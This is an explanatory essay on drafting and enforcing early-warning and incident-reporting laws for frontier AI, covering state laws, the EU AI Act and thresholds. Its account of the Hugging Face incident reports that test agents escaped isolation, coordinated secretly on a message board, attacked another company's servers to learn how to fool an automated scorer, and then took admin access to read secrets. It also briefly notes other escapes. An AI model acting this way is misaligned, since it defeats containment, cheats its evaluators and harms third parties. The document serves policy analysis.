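# Mandatory early warning and coordination for catastrophic AI risk: how such rules are drafted, run and enforced

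## What an early warning mandate does, and the incidents that tested the idea

An early warning mandate is a law that requires developers of the most capable AI models to look for signs of catastrophic danger and report them before harm occurs. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had such duties for decades, but in AI they are new and so far partial. In 2025, California enacted SB 53, the first American law with elements of an early warning mandate. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for such models. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report when their AI systems break out of a test.

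### The terms

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large damage from one event. The state laws set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* gives these figures for California. No AI incident has yet come near that scale, so the laws have to rely on warning signs.

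The duties fall on frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models. A frontier model is at or near the limit of current capability, and statutes usually define it by the amount of computation used to train it. A "large" frontier developer also exceeds a revenue threshold, which in California is $500 million a year. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that the bill's sponsors had raised the threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns.

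One sign of danger is a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before harm occurs, such as a score on a test of dangerous capability. In 2025 Google reported that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyber attacks. Google meant that a revision within the next few months might reach its "critical capability level", the point at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact cyber attack by a factor of ten or more. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached that level, and nobody had been hurt. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the result among its evidence that risks were growing.

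A near miss is an event that caused no reportable harm but plausibly could have. One example is an agent (an AI model that takes actions with software tools, largely unsupervised) that gets onto the internet against its operator's rules and then does nothing much there. Under most accident-reporting law, the duty to report begins with an injury. An early warning mandate tries to start that duty earlier, at a test score or a near miss, because the first accident from a catastrophic risk may do too much harm for regulators to wait and learn from it.

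### Five links

A warning prevents harm only if five steps all succeed. Someone must detect a sign of danger, and someone must report it. An authority must then assess the report, others who face the same danger must hear of it, and someone must act.

Suppose each of the five works 80% of the time, a figure chosen for illustration and not an estimate of any real system. If they fail independently of one another, the chance that all five work is

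0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

or about one warning in three. Making detection perfect and leaving the rest alone raises that only to 41%. For the whole chain to work 80% of the time, each link would have to work about 96% of the time.

Independence is a strong assumption. The chain could work as often as 80% of the time if every link fails on the same hard cases, but it would lose every warning if each link failed on a different fifth of them. In every case, the chain is no more reliable than its weakest link. A legislature therefore achieves very little by tightening reporting deadlines if nobody at the receiving end can judge a report.

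### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company whose online platform lets developers share AI models and datasets. The internal tests measured how well the models could carry out cyber attacks. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them in an environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet, but they got past those controls. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release, which carried out most of the attack. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

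The best count of the agents comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Roughly 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack.

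The table sets out who knew what and when, from OpenAI's technical report and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew, and whom they told |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in OpenAI training runs reach the internet against the rules and leave one another notes on an internal server | An internal OpenAI team sees instances of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity in the research network | On-call staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
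| 5–7 July | A second alert; responders find that someone or something has taken administrator control of the same server software | OpenAI takes it offline, tells the software's maker about the flaw on 6 July, and resumes cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects an intruder but cannot tell whose |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publishes its disclosure | The public learns of the attack; Hugging Face has also told law enforcement |
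| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face | OpenAI asks as a customer, to check on its own data |
| 19 July | A third alert at OpenAI | Staff investigate and at first see no connection with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its first public statement | The public learns whose agents they were |

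Detection, the step that most people worry about, worked repeatedly. The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, and the internal team's observation in May came more than six weeks before. The failure came after detection, when somebody had to judge what the signs meant. Even in early July, OpenAI writes, the significance of the agents' messages was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) said more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The signals do look clearer in hindsight, since a busy research network presumably produces many alerts that lead nowhere. But OpenAI's staff had correctly identified the source of the June alert the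 same day.

In the week after the attack, Hugging Face had no suspect despite having recorded more than 17,000 events from the intruder, and OpenAI, which had the suspect, did not know there was a victim. A set of stolen credentials found in both investigations linked the two cases four days after Hugging Face had gone public. One consequence of the delay was that, on 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator-level access to part of the company's own cloud infrastructure. Axios reports that agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

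A mandate might have stopped the attack, but only a fairly demanding one. A duty to report harm would have done nothing before 11 July, because there was no harm to report. A duty to report near misses might have brought the June episode to the attention of someone outside OpenAI, who would then have had two weeks to notice what the company's own staff had missed. It is disputed whether any law that existed at the time required OpenAI to report even the finished attack. A Californian official said that it "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable in the EU, while Fischer and Presta call that unclear.

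### What the voluntary investigations covered

Most of this account comes from information that OpenAI chose to provide. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) shared preliminary findings the day after it made the connection. It later hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its findings and gave METR and Redwood access.

Wijk and colleagues worked unpaid on OpenAI's premises for six days in total and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI had first said that the models broke in to steal test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it. A regulator would want to know which explanation is right, because hiding the answer keys better would fix only the first problem.

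The investigation's terms were narrow, though. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The scope covered 26 June to 13 July, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The scope excluded the events of May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. The facts that matter most for early warning (who saw the signs in May and June, and why the tests continued) therefore come from OpenAI's own account. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it remained an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

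### Whether to compel

The argument for mandatory disclosure starts with the fact that only OpenAI had the logs and transcripts, so outsiders saw only what it let them see. Disclosure also exposes a company to legal risk. By late August Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI, and on 16 November California's attorney general sued it over the Hugging Face attack and at least 80 other alleged incidents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). The suit attacks OpenAI's safeguards and oversight, not its candour, but a rival's lawyers could still read it as a reason to publish less.

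Companies appear to delay or withhold disclosure of incidents. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment, according to Fischer and Presta. They also report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government about a separate breach. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief of September 2026, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI firms, breached companies and government evaluators, a list that does not include the official reporting systems.

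*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* (Branch, 2026) argues that Congress should set enforceable standards rather than leave the decisions to the companies with the most to gain from speed. Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the legislators behind the three state laws, called on the companies in September to agree on a safety pact. They likewise said they did not see the pact as a replacement for government action (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

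Opponents have argued mostly against an earlier, stricter bill, Wiener's SB 1047 of 2024, which would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Eight of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's concerns were "hypothetical", some technology executives called them science fiction, and OpenAI's leadership opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it. Escaping agents are no longer hypothetical, though an AI-caused disaster with 50 deaths still is. Two of the signatories, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, told Mission Local in 2026 that they did not regret their opposition. Khanna's reason is that regulation belongs at the federal level, which is an objection to a state imposing the duty more than to the duty itself. OpenAI has changed its position more than they have and now wants SB 53 strengthened.

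A stronger version of the objection is that early rules target the wrong thing and then stay in place. SB 53 is some evidence for this, since by the state's reading, the first large incident after the law passed did not meet its reporting threshold. Newsom's office responds that the law "was designed to be updated".

Legislators took the complaint about burden most seriously. Besides raising the revenue threshold, they dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has a related concern and says the law does not aim to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

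Some companies did disclose incidents voluntarily. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Anthropic and Meta then published incidents of their own. Six companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and audits, which Fischer and Presta count as growing self-governance. These steps count in the companies' favour, and Wijk and colleagues call their access an excellent precedent. But OpenAI disclosed the incident five days after Hugging Face had, and nobody knows what it would have published if Hugging Face had never noticed the intruder.

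The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, an assessment by 96 experts led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, named the "evidence dilemma" that underlies the whole dispute. Governments may impose useless rules if they act on thin evidence, but waiting for strong evidence may mean getting it only when the harm occurs. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi et al. (2026) interpret SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma by making the evidence arrive sooner.

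The reasoning comes from the California Report, which Newsom commissioned around the time of his veto. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence includes more than observed harm, since we can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. They also ask policymakers to count only marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to existing dangers. Because experts disagree about what the present evidence shows, the report recommends policies that generate more of it, such as public disclosure, access for outside researchers and the reporting of adverse events. Under the approach it calls "trust but verify", companies, which know the most, may design their own precautions, and others check their claims. To show why outside checks are needed, the report cites tobacco companies that suppressed independent research into their products and energy companies that documented climate risks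 internally while misrepresenting critical data in public. It is careful not to ascribe the same motives to AI developers.

This is a good answer to the charge that a duty to report is premature. If the danger turns out to be small, the public has paid for some staff time and reports of little use. If it turns out to be large, the authorities have a record to work from. The answer is much weaker for a duty to halt training or withdraw a model, because a false alarm is then expensive. A reporting law also produces evidence only about the events its drafters thought to include. SB 53 had been law for less than a year when about 700 agents attacked another company, and according to the state, the law did not require anyone to report the attack.

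## Choosing the legal instrument

A duty to report an AI incident can come from a statute, a clause in a purchase contract, or a statement that officials give to a journalist. Even if the wording is identical, these instruments differ in who can create the duty, how long that takes, what happens to a company that ignores it, and who can end it. The speeds in the table are approximate.

| Instrument | Who can create it | How fast | Force | How it ends |
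|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, usually with the executive's signature | About a year in California, often longer in Congress | Whatever penalties the text provides | Repeal, a court ruling, an expiry date or pre-emption |
| Agency rule | An agency with power under an existing statute | One to several years | Binding, within the limits of that power | A new rule, a court ruling or an act of Congress |
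| Code of practice backed by statute | A regulator and outside experts | About nine months in the EU | Optional, but the duty beneath it is compulsory | Revision, or replacement by a formal standard |
| Emergency economic powers | The president, under a statute | Months | Fines or prison for wilful refusal | One signature by the next president |
| Contract condition | Any government buyer | The next contract or renewal | Loss of the contract, damages | With the contract |
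| Licence | An agency that a statute allows to forbid the activity | Years to set up | No licence, no activity | Expiry, revocation or repeal |
| Executive demand | The president or senior officials | A day | None of its own | When officials stop pressing |
| Voluntary accord | Companies, with or without a government | Days or weeks | Reputation, perhaps the law on deception | When a signatory walks away |

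### Statutes, and the rules and codes beneath them

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, Newsom signed it on 29 September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Removing it would take another act of the legislature, a successful lawsuit or a federal law that displaces it.

Congress has moved more slowly, partly because of its own procedure. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft AI package on 4 June 2026. A single bill might have gone to eight committees, so they split it up. The FRONTIER Act, which covers catastrophic risk, would make companies that train frontier models report safety incidents and submit to outside review. In mid-September Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing in November, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), and he called the process "frustratingly slow". That month, Speaker Mike Johnson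 said Congress could not rush AI legislation. The House had one working week left before the midterm elections, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

A statute can also leave incident reporting optional. Under Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, companies could choose whether to report AI incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The bill would, however, require a developer to register a frontier model and, at least 21 days before release, give the National Security Agency access to it, including its weights (the learned numbers that make the model work). A developer that withheld access would have seven days to comply before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But the fine would accrue for each day the model is available without "voluntary security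 guidance" from the agency. The penalty for breaking a compulsory duty would therefore depend on guidance that the bill calls voluntary, which a developer would surely raise in its defence.

An agency can write a binding rule without going back to the legislature if an existing statute gives it the power. US bank regulators had that power when they proposed a rule in January 2021 requiring banks to give quick notice of serious computer incidents. Banks had to comply from May 2022. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been much slower. Congress told it in March 2022 to write incident-reporting rules for critical infrastructure, but the agency published its proposal two years later and missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version.

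No federal agency has power over AI developers comparable to a bank regulator's power over banks. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency makes rules of great economic or political significance. That test might not apply to a modest reporting requirement, but an agency that stretched an old statute to cover AI should expect a lawsuit.

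The EU used both a statute and a code of practice. Article 55 of the AI Act sets out in a few lines the duty to report serious incidents, and the code describes how to comply. Independent experts drafted the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants. A company may decline to sign it, as Meta did, but must then show the AI Office by other adequate means that it complies with the Act. The EU can revise the code as models change without reopening the Act, which took more than three years to pass. The drawback is that the companies under the duty have a say in how the code is written. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October 2026 that the Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

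The next table gives the status of the main laws and bills in early December 2026.

| Measure | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Enacted, takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| AI Act | EU | In force since August 2024. Duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
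| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | EU | Published on 10 July 2025, voluntary |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal) | US Senate | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (Moran) | US House | Introduced on 25 June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | US House | Introduced on 23 July 2026, with the Energy and Commerce Committee |
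| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | US Senate | Text published in 2026, with bill number and committee still blank |

All the binding law in the table comes from the states and the EU. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill is the most direct of the federal bills. It would require frontier AI developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Moran is also a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, which concerns shutting systems down.

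### The federal duty of 2023 to 2025

The United States has already used emergency economic powers to require AI developers to report to the federal government. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute that lets the president steer industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to demand information from companies. Wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

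The order told the Commerce Department to collect information from developers of the largest models about their training runs, who held the models' weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Commerce would therefore receive leading indicators, in some cases before a model's release. The order did not specifically require incident reports, so the government would have learned of an escape from a test environment only if the developer counted it as a test result.

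In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule. It would have required developers to report every quarter any qualifying training run planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. The department never issued a final version. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

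Critics of the legal theory also said that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defence, and that requiring routine safety reports from a peacetime software industry stretched it too far. In the department's favour, it had long used section 705 to survey industries that matter to defence, and a government can hardly plan around AI models without knowing what they can do. No court settled the point before Trump revoked the order. The revocation didn't change the Act, so a later president could try again, although the Act's main powers lapse unless Congress renews them periodically.

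Emergency powers suit a government that needs information within months and cannot wait for legislation. They are less suited to early warning, because reports become more valuable as they accumulate over years, and this reporting duty did not outlast the term of the president who created it.

### Contracts and licences

A government can also write the duty into its procurement contracts. A standard clause in US defence contracts requires contractors to report cyber incidents that affect protected defence information within 72 hours of discovery. Adding a similar clause to contracts for AI models would not require a new law. But the clause would bind only companies that sell to the government, and it would cover only what its wording specifies. A clause limited to the purchased product, for example, would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which came out of internal tests.

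A licence makes the duty a condition of doing business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke the licence of a reactor operator that fails to report events, and its inspectors work permanently at the plants. AI developers in the United States need no such licence. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close, since it would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy evaluation programme.

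The Trump administration's position on licensing is unclear. The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a software vulnerability clearinghouse that works with industry. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order emphasises voluntary participation and rejects mandatory approval. Within two weeks, the administration had forced Anthropic to disable its newest and most powerful models. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that the company described the national security concerns behind the move as unspecified. Insurance Journal (2026) concluded that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime that the order disclaimed. A licence has published conditions and a route of appeal, whereas these decisions were made through "improvised channels",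 according to Axios's *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026).

### The accord and the demand of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). As National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes it, the accord has four layers:

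- internal controls on models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an external auditor or evaluator
- a board committee that oversees the reports of both

According to National Law Review, the accord is not legally binding and provides for no penalties or supervising agency. Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers involves telling the government or another company about an incident.

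That gap became visible within ten days. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them. The next day the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had set up on 4 October, said that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) broke the story. The Force called disclosure a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

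Officials cannot create a legal duty just by announcing it. In the leading case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court reviewed President Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War and ruled that a president's power to act must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress. The Defense Production Act might authorize officials to demand AI reports, but a demand made under the Act would normally cite the Act.

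The Force's later conduct suggests that it had no such authority. It formally adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They put Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Companies probably still had no mandatory reporting requirements on 17 October, when the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, explained why it was considering them (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*).

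The Force's leaders warned that "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated", and companies may take that seriously after what happened in June. But June is a poor guide to how well a reporting demand works, because officials can check whether a model is still available more easily than they can discover an incident that a company has kept quiet. They cannot see such an incident, so the demand works least well on the companies that most need it.

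On 3 December the administration and the signatories set dates for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance. None of these dates concerns reporting incidents to the government.

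The milestones get their authority from the companies' own consent, but they could still acquire some legal force indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promises to hire an auditor and does not might face a claim. A promise that the company "will aim to" hire one is much harder to break. Securities law could matter too, since a company that sells shares to the public is liable for misleading its investors, and Anthropic filed for a public offering in October.

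About 400 scientists from 34 countries argued in an open letter on 13 October that voluntary commitments are not enough. They asked for an international body with a registry of serious security incidents, according to Report. The argument for the accord is that it already exists. Six competitors agreed to outside auditors in a month when the House had one working week, and the Force made its demand a day after Anthropic notified the State Department. The Force also has to send its recommendations to the president within 120 days. They are due in the first half of February 2027, whether the period began on 4 October, according to MeriTalk, or at the meeting of 15 October, according to Stan.

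But neither the demand nor the accord is adequate as a permanent basis for early warning. Plaintiffs and prosecutors can also use a candid report, as Hoefer points out, and a task force cannot promise that a state attorney general will never do so. Legislation can offer that protection, penalize failure to report, and give some assurance that the duty will survive the next election. The EU's division of labour looks like the best model, with the duty, the penalty and the protections in the statute, and the details that will go out of date in a code or an agency rule.

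### Reporting to the government and reporting to the public

In the United States, even a well-drafted statute must comply with the Constitution. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it, and companies have used it to challenge disclosure laws.

Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), courts are lenient when a law makes a business publish purely factual and uncontroversial information about its own services. They are much stricter when the required statement involves opinion or a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that part of a California law probably violated the First Amendment. That part made large social media companies report to the attorney general how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and the attorney general was to publish the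 reports.

A confidential report to a regulator is easier to defend in court than a public one. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission which securities it held. A federal appeals court upheld the duty to report to the Commission but declined to rule on publication, because the Commission had not yet decided whether to publish. A company that fills in a form for a regulator isn't addressing the public or endorsing a message, and government depends on mandatory reports such as tax returns and accident reports.

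However, a reporting duty may be unconstitutional even if the reports stay confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the appeals court that decided *X Corp.* considered another Californian law. It required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, and to give the assessments to the state confidentially on request. The court found the requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies judge the content of speech for the state. It added that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable.

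The safest duty to impose is therefore one to report facts in confidence: what an agent did, when, and to whose systems. A duty to give an opinion on whether a model's political or persuasive output is dangerous would be much more open to legal challenge, even in a sealed report. SB 53 imposes both confidential and public duties. Its incident reports go to the state and are exempt from California's public records law, while large developers must publish their safety frameworks. The publication duty is more likely to be challenged in court.

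Publishing trade secrets carries a separate risk. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe compensation for taking property if it publishes trade secrets that a company submitted under a legal promise of confidentiality. A regulator can reduce both risks by publishing summaries in its own words, without the technical details.

### Inspection without a warrant

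The Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches, does little to stop a government from requiring companies to file reports. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may demand reports from a company if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant.

An agency may need a warrant to send inspectors onto a company's premises. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho turned away a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with him. Such a warrant is fairly easy to get, because the agency can show that it chose the business under a neutral inspection plan instead of providing evidence of a violation. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company first, so surprise inspections remain possible.

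Under *New York v. Burger* (1987), inspectors may search businesses in closely regulated industries without a warrant if three conditions hold. The government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspection must be necessary to serve it, and the statute must limit the inspectors' discretion and make clear to owners what to expect. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and vehicle scrapyards. It refused to add hotels, although governments have regulated innkeepers for centuries. The case for adding frontier AI would be weak, since its first American safety statute took effect only in January 2026.

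*Patel* also requires that a business outside those industries be able to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand for its records before it faces a penalty for refusing. A statute that gives inspectors access to a developer's logs should therefore provide for quick review, and for an administrative warrant if the developer refuses entry. A developer can instead consent in advance as a condition of a contract or licence. Without consent, a warrant or an emergency, an inspector refused entry would probably have to leave.

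## Deciding which developers, models and stages are covered

After choosing the type of rule, a legislature has to decide whom it will bind. Drafters have done this in four ways: by the computation used to train a model, by the developer's revenue, by an official finding that a model is dangerous, and by compulsory registration. They also have to decide when the duty starts, because a model can spend months inside a company before any customer sees it.

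### Computation

The laws measure training computation in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a section of the RAISE Act, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the same figure for California. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A company above that threshold can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can also apply the rules to a model below it.

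As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (a learned number in the model) and each token (roughly a word) of training text. A model with a trillion parameters that learns from 17 trillion tokens takes

6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^26

operations. On Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their rated speed and rented at $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million.

A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so it knows months ahead whether the duty will apply, without testing the model. New York also counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

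The count does not clearly include distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one and gains much of its ability with little computing. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law, which follows California's, has no clause on distilled models.

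### How a fixed threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / g^t operations in t years. After two years:

- at threefold a year, 10^26 / 9 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25
- at sixfold a year, 10^26 / 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

In the first case, a company could match a model at today's American threshold with a ninth of the computation and have no duties under the American laws. Its model would still be just above the EU's threshold. In the second case, the model would be below both thresholds.

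Biden's executive order used the American figure of 10^26 in October 2023, before the state laws did. A threefold reduction each year would bring 10^26 down to about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years.

These rates are very uncertain. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so threefold is close to the central estimate and sixfold is just outside the range. But their data end in 2023, and they measured how well models predict text, which is quite different from how well a model can run a cyber attack.

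Comparing two well-known models gives a rough check on the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that training GPT-4 (March 2023) took about 2 × 10^25 operations, though OpenAI never published the figure. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a sixth of GPT-4's total after 21 months, close to what a threefold yearly fall would give. DeepSeek-V3 was also better on most benchmarks, so the true rate was probably higher.

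The threshold will also become too broad over time. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, more companies will cross 10^26 with models that are far behind the frontier. A fixed number will therefore miss some dangerous small models and catch some harmless large ones, and moving it in either direction will reduce one problem but worsen the other.

### Who may move the line

California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to change the definitions. The department can only recommend changes, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, so changing a threshold requires a new law. New York's supervising office will include any recommended updates in a yearly report starting in 2028. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself, subject to a veto by the Parliament or the member states.

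Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), an under secretary of commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, with 180 days' notice, but never lower them. This is odd because the bill lists "advances in algorithmic" efficiency among the factors to consider, and those advances are the main reason to lower a threshold. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, asks Congress to do the reverse and allow only reductions. Allowing changes in both directions seems better than either, since a threshold can become too high or too low over time.

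Giving a regulator discretion over the threshold has its own risks. A regulator under pressure from industry could raise the threshold until it covers almost no one, and a hostile one could set it to cover a single company. The second risk is plausible, given that the administration forced Anthropic to disable its newest models in June 2026. Developers also plan training runs long in advance and need to know the rules when they do. A statute can limit these risks by setting upper and lower bounds, requiring the regulator to publish its reasons, and requiring advance notice of changes, as the FRONTIER Act does for increases.

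### Revenue

California and New York require all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents and to publish a transparency report when they release a model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from their internal use of models.

The revenue threshold matters more than this division suggests, because both laws impose civil penalties only on large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* shows this for New York, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) shows it for California. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must report incidents but faces no fine under either law if it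 fails to.

Revenue is a fair measure of whether a developer can afford the paperwork, but a poor measure of how much danger it poses. Under a revenue threshold, a laboratory with rich investors and nothing to sell never counts as "large". The Canary Institute's commentary calls this the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was, by its account, valued at $32 billion.

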